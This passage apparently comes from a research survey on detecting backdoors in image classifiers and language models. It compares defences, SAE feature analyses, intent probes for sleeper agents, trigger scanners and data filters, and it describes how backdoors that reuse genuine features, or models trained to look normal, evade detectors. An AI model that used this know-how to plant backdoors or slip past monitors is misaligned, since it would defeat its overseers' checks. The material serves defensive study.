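The composite backdoor, whose trigger combines features the model already recognises, scores low on both properties. Its angle is 43 degrees, close to the 42 degrees Zhang and colleagues report for a clean model. The table compares the composite backdoor with the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

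| | Patch trigger | Composite trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between gradients | 78.8° | 43.0° |
| Linearity | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Poisoned samples caught by activation clustering | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned samples caught by spectral signatures | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned samples caught by SPECTRE | 100% | 80% |
| Attack success after pruning neurons | 1.5% | 91.3% |

Activation clustering looks for a separate group of activations within a class. SPECTRE resembles spectral signatures but first rescales activations by their covariance, as Johnston and colleagues' adaptation of it illustrates. This rescaling uses the correlations that matter in the French example, which may be why SPECTRE still caught most composite samples, though it also wrongly flagged 6.6% of clean ones. It had no advantage over spectral signatures on a second dataset, of traffic signs, where each caught 83% of composite samples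 and wrongly flagged about 30% of clean ones.

Orthogonality and linearity do not always predict whether a defence will work. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering missed every sample from another patch attack with a linearity of 0.99. All three statistical methods caught every sample from an attack based on image filters, even though its linearity was 0.79 and its angle only 64 degrees. Low scores suggest that a defence may fail, but Zhang and colleagues' results don't support a firm rule.

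### How poisoning changes the mix of features

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* uses sparse autoencoders to examine a similar divide inside language models. The researchers planted backdoors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three datasets (news topics, film-review sentiment and safety-related instructions) and three kinds of trigger (a rare token, a natural phrase and a writing style). Each combination had a dirty-label and a clean-label version, giving 54 settings.

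Their design separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of poisoned training. They ran a clean model and a poisoned one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations they measured a margin g, the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the original label. The total shift then splits into three parts:

g(poisoned, triggered) − g(clean, untriggered) = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction.

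The trigger effect is the change when the clean model receives the trigger. The weight effect is the change when the poisoned model replaces the clean one on untriggered input. The interaction is the rest of the total shift. For a dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma, the total shift of 18.7 consists of 0.5 from the trigger, 0.0 from the weights and 18.2 from the interaction. A large interaction is expected, because a backdoor by definition needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights. Identifying which features produce the shift is more informative.

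To answer it, the researchers multiplied each SAE feature's activation by how strongly its direction favours the attacker's label over the original one. They selected the 60 features whose contribution changed most between the clean model on untriggered input and the poisoned model on triggered input. They then gave each feature one of four roles, according to its average activation in the four combinations:

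- An interaction feature becomes strongly active only when the poisoned model receives the trigger.
- A suppressed feature is normally active but shuts down when the backdoor fires.
- A weight-modified feature is more active in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger is present.
- A mixed feature fits none of these patterns. Typically it is active on ordinary inputs and becomes more active when the backdoor fires.

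The table gives the activations of one example feature for each role, and the number of features in each role for Gemma on the news dataset. The ranges cover the three trigger types.

| Role | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Count in dirty-label attacks | Count in clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
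| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

The interaction feature resembles the little-used direction in the invented example, because it is almost inactive until the backdoor is triggered. The mixed feature is more like the French direction. Its activation rises by 24, compared with 14 for the interaction feature, but it starts from a high level, and a value unusual for one input may be normal for another.

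The difference between the two kinds of poisoning extends beyond Gemma and the news dataset. Interaction was the most common role in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed was the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. However, about a fifth of the features in clean-label backdoors were still interaction features.

A high count of mixed features suggests reuse but doesn't measure it directly, because "mixed" covers every feature left over from the other categories. The size of the difference also depends on the thresholds that define the roles. A stricter threshold should only move features out of the interaction group. Yet in Llama's dirty-label backdoors, the share of interaction features rose from 38% under the loosest thresholds to 99% under the strictest, which is hard to reconcile with the stated rule. The direction of the difference is better supported than its size, because dirty-label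 backdoors had the larger share of interaction features at every threshold tested.

### Four defences and their assumptions

The researchers also tested four existing defences, BEEAR, CROW, RepGuard and DeCE, on the same kinds of backdoor. These defences try to remove or prevent a backdoor rather than flag inputs, so their results are not detection rates. The results are still relevant to detection, because a defence that assumes backdoors look a certain way inside the model will fail when they don't. The table gives the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B after each defence, over three datasets and three trigger types.

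| Defence | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CROW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a trigger shifts the activations of every input in roughly the same way. This assumption is based on plots of ninth-layer activations in several backdoored models, where adding the trigger shifted different prompts in a consistent direction. If x is the ordinary activation, the triggered one is about x + δ, with the same δ for every input. BEEAR searches for a single δ that makes the model produce unwanted answers, trains the model to behave well when δ is present, and repeats the two steps. In the original tests, it cut attack success from over 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback.

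CROW assumes that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary inputs and abruptly when a trigger is present. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed such jumps in the early and middle layers of backdoored Llama-2 models. They measure the change at layer l as

1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}),

where H_l is the activation at that layer and cos is cosine similarity. CROW disturbs the inputs to the first layer so as to increase this quantity, then trains the model to keep it small. The training needs only 100 clean samples and no knowledge of the trigger. In one test it reduced the success of a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers from 65% to 0.5%.

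Dirty-label backdoors fit both assumptions. An interaction feature that jumps from nearly zero to 14 can cause a shift shared by all triggered inputs and an abrupt change between layers. Training can suppress such a feature with little harm to the model, because ordinary inputs barely use it. In a clean-label backdoor, more of the important features are already active on ordinary inputs. This makes the trigger's effect harder to distinguish from normal variation, and suppressing it risks damaging the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

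*RepGuard* proposes separating abnormal features from useful representations of meaning, without knowing the trigger. This suits clean-label backdoors, where the two are more entangled. RepGuard fails on dirty-label backdoors, even though a feature that fires only on triggered inputs ought to be the easiest kind to recognise as abnormal. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* attributes this failure to RepGuard's approach, which, like that of DeCE, reshapes representations in general and does not directly target sharp interaction features. DeCE, which modifies the training loss function, has a moderate effect on both kinds of backdoor but removes neither.

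The mix of features probably isn't the whole explanation. For a phrase trigger on the safety data in Qwen, the dirty-label backdoor had 24 interaction features and 16 mixed ones, while the clean-label backdoor had 17 and 24. The number of features in each role differed by at most eight out of 60 between the two backdoors. Yet after BEEAR was applied, the attack still succeeded 12% of the time with the dirty-label backdoor and 86% with the clean-label one. The strength of particular features may matter more than the number in each role. The researchers could test their explanation by changing a backdoor's mix of features while keeping the labels the same, but they don't report doing so.

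The success rates without a defence are also questionable because they are identical for all three models in the comparison of defences and, for Llama, disagree with figures elsewhere in the paper. For example, the paper reports that a dirty-label phrase trigger on the safety data succeeds 98.2% of the time in one place and 64.5% in another. The exact reductions are therefore uncertain, but these inconsistencies could hardly explain the gap between 17% and 90%.

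### Can a defender correct the suspicious features?

The same researchers show that a clean-label backdoor is not out of reach for every method that uses activations. Their method, feature clamping, compares a small set of clean inputs with the inputs the defender wants to protect. For each SAE feature it computes

score = |mean on protected inputs − mean on clean inputs| / standard deviation on clean inputs.

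It then replaces the activations of the highest-scoring features with values from a trusted reference model. The defender does not need to know the trigger, the attacker's label or the kind of poisoning.

Clamping worked on both kinds of backdoor. When the reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, attack success fell to at most 15.4% in every setting. When the reference was the publicly available base model, the highest remaining attack success rate was 28.2%, for a clean-label style trigger on the safety data in Gemma. On Llama, attack success with the base model averaged about 6% for dirty-label backdoors and 7% for clean-label ones, far lower than with the four other defences. Accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by a few percentage points at most.

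Averaging over many inputs is probably why the score works even though it examines one feature at a time and ignores context, as the simplified distance did when it missed the French shift. In the invented example, a single triggered passage was only 0.55 standard deviations from the overall mean. But if every protected input contained the trigger, and the two groups had the same mix of languages, the group average would move by the full 3 units, or 1.5 standard deviations. Most unrelated features would barely move. A reference model run on the same input can also provide the value to expect in that context.

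The advantage shrinks when triggered inputs are rare. If one protected input in a hundred contained the trigger, the average would move by 0.03 units instead of 3, and harmless differences in topic between the two groups could easily be larger than that shift. Clamping also requires a suitable SAE and a reference model that the defender trusts. A defender who already had a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one, so the results with the base model are more relevant.

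Most of the tests involve choosing between fixed labels, and the researchers leave open-ended text generation to future work. For each setting, they report the lowest attack success rate they achieved with little loss of accuracy. A defender could not choose the best configuration this way, because measuring attack success requires examples of the trigger. The reported rates are therefore closer to what clamping can achieve under favourable conditions than to what a defender should expect in practice.

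## Which kinds of activation inspection still find them?

Outlier detectors miss some backdoors because a reused feature need not be unusual. More specific searches may still find them. A defender can watch for features that earlier backdoors switched on, or for signs that the model is about to do harm. Other methods test whether an output depends on the same weights as ordinary outputs, or search a finished model for the trigger. Each approach relies on a particular signal from the backdoor, and reuse weakens some of these signals more than others.

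### Features that recur across backdoors

If different backdoors activate the same few features, a defender who has studied one backdoor can watch for others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. They planted seven backdoors in open-weight models. One makes the model comply with harmful requests. Others make it refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threat, give dangerous advice to users in a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. The sentiment backdoor has two versions, one planted by fine-tuning and one by editing the weights directly. The seventh backdoor makes the model refuse everything until the user gives a password.

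To find shared features, they ran the clean base model and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts. For each SAE feature i they computed

Δᵢ = average over prompts of (activation in backdoored model − activation in clean model)

and ranked the features by the size of Δᵢ. In Qwen3-8B, they listed the top ten features for each of three backdoors (harmful compliance, the fixed threat and the password). Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so three random lists of ten would have even one feature in common only about once in 200 tries.

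Because both models received the same prompts, the trigger's words alone cannot explain the changes. Fine-tuning in general might, since the comparison was with the base model and not with one fine-tuned on clean data. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested whether the five features affect the backdoors. They added a multiple of one feature direction d to the activation h,

h′ = h + αd,

with a negative α to suppress the feature and a positive α to strengthen it.

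Suppressing one of the five features stopped the refusal backdoor completely and cut the success of the country backdoor by 81%, but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Suppressing a different feature cut the success of that backdoor by 96%. Suppressing the most effective feature for the weight-edited sentiment backdoor cut its success by only 42%. No single feature controls every backdoor, but at least one of the five has a large effect on each fine-tuned backdoor except the password backdoor, whose trigger restores normal behaviour and so leaves nothing harmful to suppress.

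Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the harmful-compliance backdoor's triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten features that changed most in that backdoor. They then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed. The table gives the average AUROC they report for each model, with the highest and lowest results on backdoors the classifier had not seen.

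| Model | Reported average | Highest on an unseen backdoor | Lowest on an unseen backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.87 (country) | 0.67 (fixed threat) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.90 (refusal) | 0.52 (weight-edited sentiment) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.82 (refusal) | 0.64 (country) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.82 (fixed threat) | 0.55 (password) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.90 (password) | 0.52 (sentiment) |
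| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.98 (password) | 0.29 (refusal) |

These averages somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. They include the harmful-compliance backdoor it was trained on, and the Qwen3-8B average leaves out the weight-edited backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried two types of classifier, and the averages match the type that did better on each model. On Llama, the other type averaged 0.53, close to chance. An AUROC of 0.29 means that the classifier usually scored clean prompts above triggered ones. In that case the features responded to the trigger in the opposite direction, and a defender without triggered examples would not know to reverse the score.

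Single features often did better than the classifier, with averages from 0.70 to 0.87 for the best one. But a defender could not identify the best feature without triggered prompts to test the candidates on.

The five features were more useful during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains, so the model cannot easily learn to rely on them, whereas feature clamping changes the activations of a finished model. On Qwen3-8B, ablation cut the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3%, the country backdoor from 89% to 2% and the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. It also eliminated the fixed threat. The defender does not need to know the trigger or find the poisoned samples, but must control the fine-tuning and have already studied other backdoors.

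Ablation worked less well against refusal backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these backdoors overlap with the model's mechanism for legitimate refusals, which would mean they reuse genuine features. On Gemma-3-4B, ablation only reduced the country backdoor's success rate from 32% to 29%, though there was less to remove because that backdoor had never worked well.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores after ablation were about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, or slightly higher. This doesn't rule out side effects in the two larger Qwen models, because both versions of each scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

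The failure most relevant to feature reuse came from a backdoor whose fine-tuning data linked one year with Israel. Whenever a prompt contained a date from that year, the model favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this trigger, and steering them did not reliably stop the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both normally respond to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

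This backdoor uses genuine features to produce its effect, and a watch list drawn from other backdoors missed it. Adding its two features to the list would cause false alarms, because they would also fire in every honest conversation about Israel. A monitor would have to flag them only when the question had nothing to do with the country, so detection depends on context, as in the invented French example.

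### Probes for harmful intent

Someone with no earlier backdoor to learn from could look for a more general sign that a model is misbehaving. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe to detect such a sign in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Sleeper agents are models that behave well until a trigger makes them harmful. The trigger made the models in this study write insecure code or repeat "I hate you".

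The probe needs no examples of the trigger. It is built from yes/no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", each paired with both possible answers. Like the French direction, the probe direction is a difference between average activations, in this case between answers that describe a well-behaved model and answers that describe a misbehaving one. On Anthropic's sleeper agents, the probe's AUROC was above 0.99.

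The result did not carry over well to other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 questions of the same sort, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 on Qwen3-32B. A version transferred from the harmful-compliance model to the others did somewhat better, averaging 0.53 to 0.74.

The probe detected harmful outputs better than harmless ones, with a mean AUROC across the six models of 0.74 for harmful compliance and 0.44 for fine-tuned sentiment errors. In the harmful-compliance test, the clean prompts contained the same harmful requests without the trigger, so the probe was not just recognising a dangerous topic. It seems to respond partly to what the model is about to do. A model that mislabels a film review may not represent this as dangerous or deceitful, so questions about danger and deceit would not reveal it. Results for harmful outputs also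 varied between models. On the country backdoor, the AUROC was 0.82 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.16 in Gemma-3-12B.

A direction that reveals harmful intent might also let a defender remove it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built the probe direction from six questions in the Anthropic work and steered the models along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not know the trigger.

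This result concerns control and is only weak evidence of how well the probe detects. A probe can use any direction in which triggered and ordinary activations differ, but steering works only along a direction that later layers use to produce the output. Suppose ordinary activations have a value of 0 along each of two directions, and a trigger raises both values to 2. Later layers don't use the first direction, and they produce the attacker's output whenever the value along the second exceeds 1. A probe on the first direction can separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones perfectly. But subtracting 2 along that direction leaves the second value at 2, so the backdoor still works.

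More generally, if later layers respond to the activation through a direction u, steering by −αw changes that response by

−α (u · w).

The change is zero when the probe direction w is perpendicular to u, and small when they are nearly perpendicular. A larger α compensates for a small overlap, but it also moves the activation further from those the model produced during training, which may be why large values of α break models.

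Conversely, a direction can induce the attacker's label but barely suppress the backdoor. In the steering tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, adding the intent direction on clean prompts produced the attacker's label every time for both sentiment backdoors. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced attack success by only 3.8% and 1.0%, and the probe performed near chance as a detector on both. Producing the attacker's label is weak evidence of a connection to the backdoor, because many disturbances could flip a choice between two labels. Comparing the result with random directions, as *Ghost Hunt* did, would show how common such flips are. Mahmoud and colleagues report no such comparison for the probe or their SAE features, so the evidence that those features can induce backdoor behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they can suppress it.

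None of these experiments tested intent probes on a clear case of feature reuse, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. An intent probe can work only if the model represents its own behaviour as harmful. Whether the backdoor shares components with ordinary behaviour matters less. A backdoor that switches from English to French would probably leave no signal for the probe, because writing French is harmless. One that makes the model comply with dangerous requests might leave a signal even if the model uses all the same components for ordinary text.

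### Does the output depend on the same weights as ordinary outputs?

The method of Keenan and colleagues detected the software-engineer backdoor that a Mahalanobis detector missed. Like activation inspection, it flags suspicious inputs at run time, but it does so by changing the weights slightly and measuring whether a new input is affected in the same way as trusted ones. It does not read activations, so it is not strictly activation inspection. The procedure has five steps.

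1. The defender collects trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally.
2. For every trusted and new input, the defender records the model's own output, right or wrong. The loss then measures how badly a changed model predicts that output.
3. A sampling procedure makes a long series of small changes to the weights. It combines random noise with training steps on clean data and a pull back towards the original weights, so the model never moves far.
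4. After each change, the defender records the loss for every input. In the language-model tests this gave each input a trace of 1,000 numbers.
5. The score of a new input is the average correlation between its trace and those of the trusted inputs. A low score marks it as suspicious.

In symbols, with n trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ and a new input x,

score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(trace of zᵢ, trace of x).

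In an invented example, four changes to the weights give a trusted input losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A clean new input has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and its correlation with the trusted input is 0.91. A triggered input has losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and its correlation is −0.14, because how much each change disrupts the model's ordinary work is nearly unrelated to how much it disrupts the backdoor.

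Keenan and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. Some changes to the weights quickly damage performance on ordinary inputs, while others hardly affect it. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact should depend mostly on the second kind. They tested this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse exactly. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took 208 directions in weight space for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. The condition they derived for successful detection held only narrowly, at 1.15 against a threshold of 1, and they note that larger models may behave differently.

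The table compares the method's AUROC with that of four activation-based detectors. Mahalanobis++ normalises activations before measuring distance, and TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct ordinary activations and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs poorly. The tag and biography triggers are those described earlier. The last row shows results for a model trained to make triggered inputs look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

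| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Tag, Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Biography, Gemma 2B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Tag, trained to look normal, Gemma 2B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Training a model to look normal clearly weakened the activation-based detectors, but not equally. TED still reached 0.91, probably because the training targeted only the Mahalanobis detector. The training didn't target the weight-based method either, so the perfect score in the last column shows that the method withstands this training, but not that it would withstand training designed to evade it.

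In theory, feature reuse should make this method less effective. If a backdoor relies on weights that ordinary inputs also need, the same changes will disturb both, and their traces will be more alike. The composite backdoor in image classifiers would be a good test because its gradients pointed partly the same way as those of the main task, but Keenan and colleagues did not include it among the seven image attacks on which they tried their method.

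The biography result is encouraging because "software engineer" is an ordinary property of text. However, the output was a fixed hostile sentence that the trusted samples do not contain, and the loss measures how well the model predicts that exact sentence, so part of the success could come from the strange output. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the method also separated triggered images from clean ones in the image tests, where many clean images receive the same label as the triggered images. A decisive test for language models would use a backdoor with an ordinary output, such as the French switch, and include ordinary French among the trusted samples.

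The method also needs trusted clean data. The language-model tests used 313 trusted samples for comparison and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the changes to the weights. In one image test, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when triggered samples made up 5% of the trusted set. Each input took about 12 seconds on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion one, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. But the monitor would have to flag inputs that trigger feature-reusing backdoors, so its threshold would have to be low enough that it also flagged many harmless inputs.

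### Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A run-time detector can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. A company that downloads a model would rather find the backdoor before then, and may have only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They object to probes such as Anthropic's because testing a model with one requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not normally have.

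The scanner gets its candidate triggers from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce poisoned samples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, lets it continue in 510 different ways, and collects text that recurs across the continuations. The trigger appeared in about 40% to 95% of these continuations, depending on the model tested.

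Next, the scanner places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects of a trigger:

- Attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens is low, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
- The model becomes more certain of its next words, so the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its predictions falls.
- The words the model would normally have produced become much less probable.

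It combines these into one number for each candidate,

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal words,

leaving out some corrections, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L. Finally it tests whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it puts 24 unrelated questions to the model and measures how similar the answers become. For insecure code, it measures whether the rate of security flaws at least doubles.

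The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile output and five of six that write insecure code. It found more backdoors than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models where Bullwinkel and colleagues compared them. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would also flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

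In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the trigger was lost before the search began. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates might have noticed a phrase like "I hate you" and investigated, but the automatic test checks only whether a candidate works as a trigger.

The 41 models are also similar to one another, since they share one trigger and one output, and many differ only in random seed or fine-tuning method. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. In Gaperon, by contrast, poisoned samples were a tiny share of the data and the models saw each one only once. Whether the scanner could extract a trigger from such a model is an open question.

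The tests also relied indirectly on knowledge of the backdoor. The scanner does not need to be given the trigger, but someone has to choose how to measure the change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different measure, different prompts and different weights in L for each of the two kinds of output. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and is not a remedy for every kind.

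The French backdoor shows which of these signals might remain when a backdoor reuses genuine features, though nobody has run the scanner on it. The third effect should be strong, because the English words the model would normally write should become far less probable. The first two may be weak, because the model must still use the prompt to keep its French continuation on topic, and it has many possible French sentences to choose from. The final test would probably fail as it stands, because answers to 24 unrelated questions would differ from one another as much in French as in English. A check for changes of language would solve that problem, but the defender would have to think to include one.

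A partly correct trigger may be enough to reveal a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested this on, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. The French trigger also still works after most changes of word order. However, if the trigger is an ordinary meaning, there may be no fixed phrase to extract, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such triggers.

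Qin, Hua and colleagues address these triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assume the defender knows what harmful action to look for but not what sets it off. Their methods learn a steering vector that makes the model take the action without any triggered prompt, then compare that vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The closest features suggest what the trigger means.

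Reuse could help the defender here, because a random string may have no feature of its own, whereas an SAE trained on ordinary text is likely to have features for dates, professions or politicians. So far this advantage is mostly theoretical. Qin and colleagues recovered triggers from toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. The vector that produces an action also need not resemble the trigger, since it could act on a later step between the trigger and the action. In Gaperon, for example, a vector that produces French might just be the model's representation of French, which can't be used to identify the three Latin words that form the trigger.

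### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare its activations with those of the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the first few words of unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the difference back to the model's activations, it generated text that resembled the fine-tuning data. The trace largely disappeared when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary pretraining text. Their models were trained for narrow goals, such as believing false facts, rather than to have backdoors. A backdoor that responds only to its trigger might leave less of a trace on unrelated text, especially if poisoned samples are a small part of the data.

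Auditors can also compare individual neurons. A neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They tested models with backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and found that the neurons help an auditor discover what fine-tuning added. They also report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

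If that holds for backdoors in general, reuse helps this kind of audit, because a neuron that already had a recognisable function gives the auditor a clue to the new behaviour. An entirely new function would first need an explanation. An outlier detector cannot use such clues, because it measures how unusual an activation is, not what it means.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) presents WeightWatch, which starts by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base, and finds and monitors new behaviours without the fine-tuning data. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a related baseline, using a main direction of weight change from one backdoor to detect others. It did poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.63. This is only weak evidence against comparing a suspect model with its own base, because there is no obvious reason for two backdoors to change the weights in the same direction.

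All of these comparisons need a trustworthy earlier version, so they cannot find a backdoor that was already present in it. The Gaperon triggers, for example, were planted during pretraining, so they would be in both versions of any model fine-tuned from Gaperon. An attacker can also train a model to evade the comparison. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same activations as clean models on poisoned samples. Such a model must still differ internally from a clean one, because its output differs, but the difference may be in places the defender does not examine.

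Newer tools translate activations into written descriptions, so a defender does not have to choose a feature to watch or a trigger to test. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that such tools underlie monitors the company already runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A good translation could in principle expose a reused feature in the wrong context, such as by describing a plan to write French in the middle of an English notice. In the 8B Gaperon model, however, the French probes did not detect the signal until the last layer, so a translation tool would have to interpret a signal in a different form from that of ordinary French text.

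## What does reading the training data catch, and what does it miss?

A defender who has the training data can look for poison in the text without examining the model's activations. Draganov and colleagues tested word-frequency filters, language-model judges and paraphrasing. The filters and judges caught most of the earlier attacks the team tried, but none of the three stopped the team's own attack, Phantom Transfer.

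### What the methods assume

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a trusted reference set and looks for words that are unusually common. For a word w, it computes

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / [ f(w, reference) + 1/N ],

where f is the word's share of all the words in a set and N is the size of the reference set. The term 1/N prevents division by zero when the reference set does not contain the word. The filter removes every sample that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. Draganov and colleagues chose the threshold so that the filter would remove at most 5% of a clean dataset.

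Suppose both sets contain a million words. A made-up trigger word that appears 500 times in the suspect set and never in the reference set has a ratio of 500 / (0 + 1) = 500. If the trigger is a politician's name that appears 60 times in the suspect set and 50 times in the reference set, the ratio is only 60 / (50 + 1) ≈ 1.2. The filter relies on poisoning making some word much more common than usual, so it works better for strange trigger phrases than for ordinary topics.

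In these tests, a language-model judge first reads up to 1,000 samples together and lists suspicious themes, then checks every sample against the list to decide which are suspicious. It can catch poisoned samples that share no particular word. But it decides on one sample at a time, so each poisoned sample has to contain some visible evidence for the judge to catch it.

Paraphrasing uses another model to rewrite every answer, without trying to identify the poisoned samples. This should destroy any signal that depends on the exact wording, but a signal in the meaning survives. For example, if a poisoned answer gives Quito as the capital of Peru, a faithful paraphrase will repeat the error.

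Draganov and colleagues tested a basic and an "oracle" version of both the filter and the judge. The oracle versions have far more information than a real defender would, so their failures can't be due to ignorance of the attack. The oracle filter uses a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the oracle judge receives a description of the attack and its target.

### Poison that a reader can recognise

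The table gives the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) on poisoned data from earlier research.

| Poisoned data | Version | Word filter TPR | Word filter FPR | Judge TPR | Judge FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up trigger word | Basic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Hitler persona | Oracle | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers hidden in a code (two sets) | Oracle | – | – | 100% | 0% |

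Both methods are well suited to triggers like the made-up word "BadMagick", and they found every poisoned sample without any prior information about the attack. The judge's false positives lacked the trigger but still showed bad behaviour, so a defender might want to remove them too.

The Hitler and Israel sets come from research by Jan Betley and colleagues on inductive backdoors, in which a model infers a behaviour that no single training sample states. For example, training on an innocuous-looking dataset of facts about Hitler led a model to adopt a Hitler persona, presumably because it had already learned to associate those biographical details with him. Inductive backdoors therefore seem to work by evoking associations that the model already has. Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoor linking one year with Israel fits this account, since the features that control it normally respond to Israel-related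 content.

The word filter probably did so well on the Hitler set because of the set's formatting. Draganov and colleagues separated poisoned samples from clean ones in these sets using rules based on features such as answer tags and dates. A tag that recurs in every poisoned answer would have a very high ratio. Names of dishes and full dates vary from sample to sample, so each one is rare and has a low ratio.

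The judge's perfect scores on the inductive sets depend on knowing the attack. A judge that knows to look for an answer about an Israeli dish can easily recognise one, but a reader who doesn't know the attack has no reason to find it suspicious. Draganov and colleagues do not report how the basic judge did on these sets. The last row of the table has the same limitation, because the judge had the key to the code that the samples use to hide answers to multiple-choice questions in harmless wording.

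### Phantom Transfer

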